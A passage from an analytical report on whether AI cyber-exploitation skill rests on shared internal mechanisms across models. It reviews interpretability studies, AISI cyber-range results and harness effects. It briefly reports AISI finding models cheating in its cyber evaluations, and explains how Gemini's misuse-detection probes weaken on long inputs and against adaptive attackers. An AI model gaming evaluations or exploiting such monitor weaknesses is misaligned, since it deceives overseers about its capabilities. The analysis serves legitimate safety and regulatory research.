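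The researchers first make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task, so each variant should still do the task in the same way. They then ask whether the original network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. They judge similarity by how well a linear mapping can turn one set of activations into the other, so a rotation alone does not count as a difference.

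If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. If they don't, the variant should nearly always be closer. The researchers make two comparisons in each of n rounds, one starting from each network, and let s be the number in which the variant was closer. The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the variant is closer in all 20, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 1 if it is closer in 10.

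To check the method, Sun and Toneva built networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list before checking it, and two used counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so ordinary accuracy tests could hardly have told them apart. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

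They then applied the method to trained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies by Merullo and others and by Tigges and others had found that two sizes of GPT-2 used one circuit for this task while Pythia models consistently used another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them.

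This result supports both sides. Within each family, the same mechanism seems to persist as models get larger, so a local criterion limited to one family might still apply to its larger models. But GPT-2 and Pythia, both transformers, appear to complete the sentences differently, so a rule based on GPT-2's circuit would miss Pythia.

Defenders of contravariance could answer that choosing between two names is easy, and that easy tasks are the ones with many solutions. That is fair, but it means the agreement within each family isn't evidence for contravariance either. If the task doesn't force a single solution, the agreement must come from something else the models share, such as their design or training data.

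The test doesn't require researchers to describe an algorithm, but they still have to know which components the task doesn't use. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits others had already found. Anyone applying the test to exploit-writing would need to locate the relevant components first.

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, two different tasks, predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech, scored 0.48. A score of about 0.45 therefore cannot by itself show that two models share a mechanism.

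Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar representations can support a claim of similar mechanisms. Leaving out some technical conditions, their result is

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(R₁, R₂) + error terms

The left-hand side is the distance between two interpretations, and d(R₁, R₂) is the distance between the networks' representations. Each κ measures how much networks that fit the same interpretation can differ internally. The error terms cover differences in the models' outputs and imperfections in the representations.

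How much the formula guarantees depends on how detailed the interpretation is, which is the problem of grain expressed mathematically. κ is small for a detailed interpretation, so closely similar representations imply closely similar interpretations, but it is large for a vague one such as "does the task", and the formula then guarantees very little.

### Transformers and Mamba

Comparing models with different architectures is a harder test of convergence than comparing models in the same family, which share an architecture. Researchers usually compare transformers with Mamba, the step-by-step design mentioned earlier.

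Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a 130-million-weight Mamba model with the 124-million-weight GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They report that the two models' circuits had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. They conclude that just 5 per cent of features could transfer from one architecture to the other because, in their view, features that look alike often encode different information.

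If that is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a mechanism by its activations. But the numbers are hard to assess because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated either kind of similarity. A functional similarity of 0.23 might mean that matching circuits do different jobs, or that disabling them has different effects. The figures therefore can't show how often the same capability has different mechanisms.

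The paper also gives a "universality score" of 78 per cent, which measures how consistently Mamba's own circuits respond to different kinds of text. This is a different measure from the activation similarity of 0.78, and it is not evidence that Mamba resembles a transformer. The circuits were less consistent on code than on ordinary language, which matters if the capability in question is exploit-writing.

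Some of the difference between the models could also come from their training data rather than their architecture. The paper describes its GPT-2 as trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and its Mamba models as trained on the Pile, which is far larger and more varied.

Another experiment shows that a tool can work differently on each architecture. Mohan and colleagues disabled the parts of Mamba and of a transformer that they had associated with knowledge of certain facts, then measured perplexity on questions about those facts. On questions about capital cities, Mamba's perplexity rose from 40 to 231, as expected if those parts were important. The transformer's fell from 121 to 79, meaning it did better without them. The researchers take such results to mean that Mamba stores facts in fewer places, but the method may also have picked out the wrong parts of the transformer.

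The observations about repeated text are easier to interpret. Transformers can continue repeated sequences with induction heads. Mamba has no explicit attention heads, but it can also recognise repeated patterns by gradually building up information in its internal state, though it needs a longer stretch of text before the ability appears. A behavioural definition of induction could cover both models, but the original mechanistic definition, as written, requires attention heads and so would not apply to Mamba.

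Transformers and Mamba may still have something in common at a coarser level of description, though. Mohan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and others as finding circuits shared by the two architectures. The mathematical correspondence between Mamba's updates and attention also suggests a similarity. An auditor could perhaps use such a correspondence to write one criterion for both, but would have to check that the criterion still excluded models without the ability.

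### Would larger models agree more?

The largest language model in these comparisons has fewer than 3 billion weights, and most are much smaller. Small models might differ because they have learned different imperfect solutions, and better models might be more alike.

Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that text and images are traces of the same world, so models that learn enough from either will come to represent that world in similar ways. According to Trott, the hypothesis predicts more similar representations among larger models trained on more data. He adds that if the hypothesis is correct, larger and better models might also arrive at more similar mechanisms.

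The second step is much less secure than the first, because models can share a representation but differ in mechanism, meaning what they do with that representation. In modular addition, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on a circle, but Clock multiplies coordinates and Pizza averages them. Similarly, two models that write exploits could both represent the length of a message and the size of the space reserved for it, but one might compare the two numbers while the other uses them only to recall a similar program from its training data.

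An average similarity score can also hide an important difference between two models. Suppose they agree perfectly on 95 of 100 equally important dimensions of a representation and not at all on the other five, for a simple average of 0.95. If those five dimensions track whether a program checks the length of its input, the models could still differ in the part that detects a missing check.

Models may also converge on the same circuits because they share training data. Developers train many models on overlapping collections of web text, and some train one model on another's outputs. If ten models learn to spot software flaws from the same worked examples, they may all adopt the method those examples teach. Their similarity would then be weak evidence about how many other methods are possible, and a developer with different data could produce a model that used another method.

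If the task itself forces models into one mechanism, they should share it even when their data and architectures differ, but if the data or architecture is responsible, changing it should change the mechanism. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training models in all four combinations of two architectures and two datasets, with several seeds of each, until they reached the same level of skill. None of the studies described above did this.

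The cause of the agreement matters to a regulator because it determines how long the agreement is likely to last. Agreement that depends on a popular dataset could disappear when developers change their data, whereas agreement forced by the task would survive such changes and be harder for a developer to evade.

### What to compare for a dangerous capability

To test the convergence reply for exploit-writing, a study would have to begin with models that can write exploits. Researchers would give them the same tools, targets and number of attempts, and record which targets each model broke into as well as its overall success rate. Otherwise they might compare two models that had the same success rate but could do different things.

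The study would also need capable models from different developers, with different architectures and training data. Researchers should not count a model and its distilled copy, or two seeds of the same model, as independent cases. They would have to follow the mechanism through the whole attack, including any steps the harness performs.

To show that two models share a mechanism, researchers should be able to use what they learn from one to predict the effect of interfering with the corresponding parts of the other. Matching activations alone would not be enough. McCann's test on the bracket network did this on a small scale, and his result is valuable mostly because the predictions could have failed. A similar study of exploit-writing should also specify in advance how detailed the match has to be.

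Models that cannot write exploits are as important to the comparison as models that can. Capable models may all use induction heads to copy variable names from a program, but a harmless chatbot may use them too. A rule that restricted every model with induction heads would cover nearly all language models. Finding many circuits that capable models share would therefore not be enough to justify a rule based on those circuits.

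Even if every model examined used the same mechanism, a small sample could not rule out that many other capable models use a different one. Suppose researchers choose ten capable models independently and at random, and find the same mechanism in all ten. If 26 per cent of capable models used some other mechanism, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.74^10 ≈ 0.049). Ruling out a share as low as 5 per cent with the same confidence would take 59 models. Few developers train frontier models, and they often borrow each other's methods, so 59 independent cases may not exist. The sample also could not include architectures that nobody has invented yet.

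## What is known about the mechanisms behind cyber-exploitation skill?

Evaluators know much more about which attacks AI systems can complete than about how the systems complete them. Interpretability researchers have begun to study parts of the skill, mainly the ability to spot flawed code, and mostly in small open models.

### Four parts of the skill

Dividing exploitation skill into four parts is enough for classification. A system has to understand what a program does, notice a flaw in it, plan a sequence of steps, and recover when a step fails.

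Each part could be realized in several ways. A model might rely on knowledge stored in its weights during training, or it might work the problem out in writing before acting. The harness might run the model many times and keep whatever works, which researchers call repeated sampling. It might also use conventional software for some of the work.

| Part of the skill | Stored knowledge | Written reasoning | Repeated sampling | Outside tools |
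|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding code | The model recognises a familiar design | The model describes what each section does | The model produces several readings, and the harness keeps the most common one | An analysis program maps how the sections connect |
| Noticing a flaw | The model recalls a similar published fault | The model lists what the code assumes and looks for exceptions | The model reviews the same code many times | A scanner picks out suspicious code |
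| Planning | The model follows a standard order of steps | The model writes a plan and revises it | The model tries several plans | The harness supplies a checklist and records progress |
| Recovering from failure | The model recognises an error and recalls the usual remedy | The model works out why the step failed | The harness starts again without any diagnosis | The harness detects the failure and restores an earlier state |

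With four methods for each of four parts, a system that used exactly one method per part could combine them in 4^4 = 256 ways. Many combinations might not work, and a real system would probably mix methods, but the table shows how much two realizers can differ. For example, a model needs some understanding of the target to work out why a step failed, while a harness can start again without it.

An auditor would also have to look in different places for different methods. Stored knowledge is in the weights. Written reasoning is in text that people can read, although it may not reflect everything the model computed. Repeated sampling and outside tools depend on the harness.

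### What success on a cyber range shows

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

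The simulated network has no active defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that they are equally skilled, since this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even if the two models tied exactly over thousands of attempts, they could still work in different ways.

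Two systems can finish a task equally often, one by being accurate and the other by recovering from mistakes. Suppose a system must complete all 32 steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. System A completes each step 96 per cent of the time and never gets a second try. System B succeeds on 80 per cent of tries but can retry each failed step once, so it also completes each step 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). Both systems would finish 0.96^32, or about 27 per cent, of their runs. Without the second try, System B would finish fewer than one run in a thousand.

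Recording which steps each system completed, and how many tries it needed, would reveal this difference, but not how the systems completed each step or whether they did so legitimately. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model cheats, its score may not demonstrate the intended capability, let alone a mechanism for it.

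Some of the ability to recover may also come from the test itself. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed results for five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still improving near the limit. The evaluators told the models whether they had completed the task, so the models did not have to judge this themselves.

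McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback on other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they let models submit one answer after another. Scores rose by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they were not. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks. Its value in a cyberattack is therefore uncertain, but a model that recovers well with feedback might do much worse without it.

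### A circuit study of vulnerability detection

The most detailed mechanistic evidence comes from *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, May 2026), which examined how Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, classifies code as vulnerable or not. The study used 472 C and C++ functions (short, named sections of a program), half with a known vulnerability and half without. All came from PrimeVul, a dataset whose labels are more reliable than most.

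Al Atiiq and colleagues compared the model's attention heads on safe and vulnerable code. The heads that differed most focused more sharply on safe code, and the researchers call them "safety detectors". They propose that the model detects familiar precautions, such as a check on the length of an input, and classifies a function as vulnerable when it finds none.

They then ablated parts of the network. To ablate a whole layer, they replaced its activations with their average over the dataset. They ran the ablations only on functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so every score starts at 100 per cent.

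| Part ablated | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Removing layer 11 cut detection from 100 to 6 per cent, which suggests that the layer is essential, but the model in which the circuit was found may not have been very good at the task. The published percentages all fit a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, so detection probably fell from 83 functions to 5. If those 83 were all the vulnerable functions that the intact model recognised, it missed about 65 per cent of the 236 in the dataset.

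The ablations are also hard to square with the idea of safety detectors. If the model calls code vulnerable whenever it finds no precautions, disabling a safety detector should produce more false alarms. But disabling the head in layer 0, one of the five that Al Atiiq and colleagues rank highest as safety detectors, mostly made the model miss real vulnerabilities. The researchers describe the model's default answer as "vulnerable" in one passage and as neutral or safe in another. Most of the ablations fit a default of "safe" better.

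Assuming the model always answered either "safe" or "vulnerable", with layer 11 ablated it called 35 per cent of the safe functions vulnerable, but only 6 per cent of the vulnerable ones. If it had only lost the relevant information, it should have called both kinds of function vulnerable about equally often. The ablation seems to have disrupted the decision in some other way, so it does not establish that layer 11 is where the model recognises flaws.

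Even this one model may use different mechanisms for different flaws. Al Atiiq and colleagues report that concurrency flaws, which arise when several parts of a program run at once, activated 70 per cent more units than memory-safety flaws. They suggest that the model has a shared core and uses specialised circuits for harder cases. But the study had only nine concurrency examples, and the higher count could come from one mechanism activating more units.

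Exploiting a vulnerability takes more than detecting it. Gemma-2-2b answered one question about each function in isolation. An attacker also has to work out whether an outsider can reach the flaw, build an attack that works against a particular system, and respond to what happens next. Even if the researchers have described the detection circuit correctly, it may therefore not be enough for exploitation. It may also be unnecessary, since a system might find a working attack by trial and error without ever classifying the code as vulnerable.

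### Similar signals in eight models

Al Atiiq and colleagues left comparisons with other models to future work. The closest thing to such a comparison is *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, October 2026), which used probes instead of circuits to study eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights. The researchers gave the models pairs of C code samples, one vulnerable and the other its fixed version.

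For each layer of a model, they calculated the average activations for the vulnerable versions, v̄, and for the fixed versions, s̄. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

They then checked pairs that they had not used to calculate d. Except in the last layers, the vulnerable version lay further along the direction than the fixed version in roughly 83 to 86 per cent of pairs, depending on the group of models, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

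Probes did much worse on single samples. At best, a probe would rank a randomly chosen vulnerable sample above a randomly chosen fixed one about 65 per cent of the time. A probe can do well on pairs but poorly on single samples because programs differ from one another far more than a program differs from its own repaired version. Suppose one program scores 9 before repair and 8 after, while another scores 4 and then 3. The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but a cut-off of 6 would label both versions of the first program vulnerable and both versions of the second safe.

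All eight models gave similar results, which mildly supports convergence. The support would be stronger if Melo and colleagues had shown that the models use this information when they judge code, or that the direction in one model corresponds to the direction in another. They caution that the direction might partly reflect whether someone has edited the code, because each pair contains the code before and after a repair. They also did not test frontier models.

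Other studies have also found information about code security inside models. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes could detect vulnerable code and did so better in larger models, whereas Melo and colleagues found almost no improvement with size. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a "code security" direction in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. In one example from that paper, activations for secure and insecure code pointed opposite ways along this direction.

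These findings concern what models represent, and much less is known about the computations that use those representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers have found detailed circuits for recalling facts but have a "limited" mechanistic understanding of how models write code.

### Probes that detect requests

Google uses probes in Gemini as a safeguard against cyberattacks, but they classify users' requests, not the model's skill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) informed this safeguard. It trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag messages asking for help with an attack.

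The probe's output is not evidence of how well a model can carry out attacks. A model can recognise a request for an exploit without being able to write one, and the probe would not activate while a very skilled model answered a harmless question.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short messages worked poorly on long ones. To see why, suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and 20 tokens that describe an attack score 1 each while all others score 0. The average is 0.2 in a message of 100 tokens but only 0.002 in a message of 10,000. With a threshold of 0.1, the probe would catch the attack in the short message but miss it in the long one.

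New probes that, for example, take the highest score instead of an average did better on long inputs. Training on varied data also helped. Training directly on long inputs achieved similar results but cost more than ten times as much. Combining a probe with a language model worked best. The probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of messages to the language model. Even so, these methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their messages to get past the safeguard.

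A probe for exploitation skill would have the same problem with length. An attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, so a probe that worked on a short coding question might fail partway through a long attack.

### Does the realizer lie in the model or the whole system?

These probes and circuits are all inside a model, but a working attack system also includes a harness, the software that runs the model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) studied how each contributes to finding vulnerabilities by testing 24 combinations of model and harness on a large program in commercial use. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time, which made it less likely that the models were recalling published reports.

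Each combination searched the code twice. Together they found 265 distinct security flaws that passed the researchers' review. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of these (60.4 per cent). Another 38 (14.3 per cent) were each found by only one model. A team of models could therefore find more flaws than any one of them, and the realizer of the team's capability would be spread across several networks.

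In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde first gave four of the models a minimal instruction to look for vulnerabilities. They then gave them detailed guidance and a map of the program, which showed how its functions connected and where outside data could flow. The information for the map came from CodeQL, a conventional program-analysis tool. The researchers scored each flaw from 2 points for low severity to 5 for critical.

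| Model | Score with minimal instruction | Score with guidance and map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54 | 100.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 160.5 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% |

One explanation is that GPT-5.5 could work out the program's structure itself, while weaker models needed CodeQL to do it for them. That would be a clear example of multiple realizability, because the same function would be performed inside the network in one system and outside it in another. Galea Curmi and Wilde similarly suggest that the CodeQL map supplied connections the weaker models might not have found unaided.

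However, the experiment changed the guidance and the map at the same time. The researchers also tested the guidance alone, and only Gemma found more flaws when the map was added. GLM-5.1 averaged 71.5 flaws with guidance alone and 42 with both. For three of the four models, the improvement therefore seems to have come from the guidance. The numbers are rough because each condition had only two runs and the results varied greatly between runs.

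GPT-5.5's results also show that performance can differ even when the total number of flaws found is the same. It found an average of 80 flaws both with the minimal instruction and with the guidance and map, but the proportion of false reports fell from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent. Galea Curmi and Wilde add that, even when the total stayed the same, the map could lead a model to fewer shallow findings and more that depended on how parts of the program connected.

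Other systems combine language models and conventional program analysis in different ways. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe IRIS, in which a language model helps specify where untrusted data could enter a program and where it could do harm, and a conventional analyser uses those specifications to look for vulnerabilities. They also describe how Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, gave a model a debugger and the ability to run code. The system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that extensive automated testing had missed.

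In IRIS, the conventional analyser is part of what realizes the capability. Groundless describes a scenario in which a harness takes over work that researchers expected to find inside the network, and IRIS makes this realistic, at least for finding flaws.

How much the model contributes can vary with the test conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark based on simulated company networks, scores a model and its harness together. The same pairing of GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 31.71 per cent with the least information and 46.34 per cent with more concrete hints. The hints may have replaced some of the searching and planning that the system would otherwise have done.

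### Comparisons between frontier models

A search found no studies comparing the mechanisms of exploitation in different frontier models, though developers may have done such work without publishing it. Nobody has shown publicly whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 use the same internal mechanisms to break into the same network. There is better evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same capability in whole systems, because people build some of them with program-analysis tools and others without.

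Outside researchers cannot examine the weights of closed models, but they could begin with open ones. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers could compare the two models' mechanisms directly if they could follow a computation through an entire attack.

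## Would two auditors find the same mechanism?

Comparing the mechanisms of two models makes sense only if researchers who study the same model reach the same answer about it, and they do not always do so. For example, the two groups who studied networks that combine reorderings of five objects gave different accounts of some of the same neurons.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible mechanistic explanations fit the same network equally well, so the evidence about that network doesn't settle which one is correct. This differs from multiple realization, where different systems have the same capability through different mechanisms. The two are easy to confuse because both leave people with more than one mechanism for a single capability.

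Even if every model that can write exploits did so by mechanism A, a rule based on A could still fail. If the usual tests supported mechanism B just as well for one of these models, one auditor could report A and another B, even though both ran the tests correctly.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. They trained one network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

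XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including these two:

XOR = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

XOR = (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A network can use either of two formulas to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One formula checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are 1. The other checks, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other input is 0. Both formulas give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, so an auditor would have to examine the network's internals to tell which one it uses.

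Researchers look for such an algorithm in one of two ways. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for parts that act like its steps. To check a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two still give the same output.

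Neither strategy led to a single explanation. When Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly in isolation. These circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. When they started from algorithms, they tried only two candidates, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

A neuron that adds its two inputs shows how one part can have several interpretations. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when they differ, and 2 when both are 1. A researcher who counts any output above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate, but one who uses a threshold of 1.5 will call it an AND gate. The rest of the circuit may or may not rule out one of these readings.

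The counts are high partly because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model contains a certain algorithm could ignore such differences in location, but not the finding that two different algorithms both passed the test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

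However, networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do many things, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they want anyone who believes this to show why.

Some evidence suggests that the ambiguity over which mechanism produces an answer shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests on trained language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. The researchers took the groups of neurons that a study would normally report as responsible for an answer and tested every subset. They often found alternative subsets that worked when a model was unsure of its answer, and found them less often when it was confident.

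### One model, thousands of analyses

An auditor normally runs only one analysis, so it matters in practice how often two reasonable analyses of the same model disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this for documents that a company might file with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their systems' "general logic", and they could offer a circuit as the description.

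Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the task from Sun and Toneva's comparison of language models, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. To find a circuit, an analyst must choose how to score each connection's importance, what to put in place of a switched-off connection, how to measure the circuit's performance, and how well it must perform. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and ran the combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the required standard.

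A fixed program then described each circuit with one of nine possible claims, based on whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the network and whether it had few, a moderate number or many components.

Mahale summarised the disagreement with two measures. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random produce different claims. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that produce claim c, then

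flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the proportion of analyses that produce the most common claim.

Suppose five of ten analyses make one claim, three make a second and two make a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69, and the modal share is 5/10, or 0.5.

For GPT-2 Small, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, at 41.1 per cent, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received both claims would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

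Mahale also proposes a filing test, under which a claim is fit to file at a tolerance of α if its modal share is at least 1 − α. Even the loosest tolerance he considered, 20 per cent, requires a modal share of 80 per cent, about twice the measured figure. The test is not very strict, because when the modal share is exactly 80 per cent and there are many analyses, between 32 and 36 per cent of pairs still disagree.

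Much of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit.

| Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses, full claim | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success, full claim | 59.4% |
| All analyses, claim about layers only | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, claim about layers only | 27.1% |

Even among pairs of circuits of the same size, about a quarter disagreed about which layers were mainly responsible. Disagreement varied widely with circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, perhaps because circuits that large reach nearly every part of the network. Among smaller circuits, 34 to 58 per cent of same-size pairs disagreed on the full claim.

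There is a good objection to counting all these analyses equally. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent, with larger circuits generally more accurate, and a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten connections. A competent auditor might throw out a circuit that was wrong about half the time, even if published software allowed it. The pool was also unbalanced, because nearly every circuit passed one of the four measures of success, while 78 per cent failed another.

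Mahale fixed the thresholds and the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes it less likely that he chose them to get a striking result. But the study has one author and covers one old, small model on one task. He planned to repeat it on a Pythia model but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The 73.2 per cent figure is therefore evidence that the problem can be severe, but it can't be used to estimate how often auditors of a frontier model would disagree.

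### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In every test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, but some tests used common words and others used rare ones.

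A standard search program extracted 75 circuits by removing each connection that made little difference to the output. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared only about 37 per cent of their connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only about 39 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from the search, and the low overlap is little evidence that the model handled rare and common words by different mechanisms.

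Makou and colleagues then tested what the connections did. They started with the connections common to every condition and added those that had appeared only for words of one frequency. In the largest model, the added connections helped 97 per cent as much with words of other frequencies as with the words the program had selected them for. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state between sentences with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 per cent of the time.

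To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two tasks. This time, connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

Mahale considered the possibility that his circuits were also interchangeable, and rejected it. Pairs of his circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time on whether an example came out right. To allow for chance, he used Cohen's kappa:

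kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, so although the circuits had similar success rates, they agreed on individual examples barely more often than chance would predict.

The equivalent figure from Makou and colleagues is that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. This is weak evidence that the circuits do the same thing, because their average accuracy was 88 to 96 per cent, and two circuits that made unrelated mistakes at those rates would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). The experiments that added connections and swapped internal states provide stronger evidence.

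The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues compared mostly accurate circuits found by one method, while Mahale included many inaccurate ones found by several. An auditor should therefore reject inaccurate circuits first, then compare the rest by what they do rather than by which connections they contain.

The same caution applies to evidence for multiple realization. If two searches of one model can return circuits that share little more than a third of their connections, finding different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia doesn't prove that the models work differently. Sun and Toneva's comparison of those families is better evidence because it also used the models' activations, though it too started from published circuits.

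### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Sometimes two analyses identify different components that both matter. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied Mamba-2, a later version of the step-by-step Mamba design. Mamba-2 groups its internal channels into heads, and each head has a gate that controls how strongly a new token changes the model's running memory. Some gates respond especially strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text.

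In the model with 2.7 billion weights, one method picked heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, and another picked the heads with the highest activations. The two sets had only 13 of 254 heads in common.

Jiang and Zhang switched off each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the first eight tokens after the marker, compared with switching off the same number of random heads. The loss rose by 1.70 nats for one set and 2.40 for the other. An increase of 1.70 nats means the probability of the correct token typically fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

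Jiang and Zhang tested whether the 13 shared heads accounted for the whole effect by switching off only the heads that the sets did not share. On the same prediction task, the heads found only by the first method still had an effect of 0.82 nats, but those found only by the second had no clear effect. On line-break prediction, both groups mattered, with effects of 6.58 and 1.68 nats respectively. So neither method had found all the important heads, although the evidence for two separately important groups depends on the task.

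This is different from the XOR network, where each of the 85 circuits could produce the behaviour by itself. Jiang and Zhang showed that removing either set damages the model, which would also happen if both belonged to one larger mechanism. Two auditors could each find a set that mattered and mistakenly conclude that it was the only one.

Jiang and Zhang did not see the same pattern in the original Mamba or in four Pythia models. They suggest the pattern arises because the channels in a Mamba-2 head must share a gate, but they had not isolated that cause. As a safeguard that takes little extra work, they propose running a second, different probe and then switching off the components that the two probes do not share.

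### What standard methods could fix

Regulators could reduce disagreement by requiring all auditors to use the same method. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. Better methods also produce more consistent results. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a method that scores connections using the path each activation takes as the input changes. Across several samples from the same dataset, the circuits it found overlapped at least as much as those found by the leading alternative, and often more.

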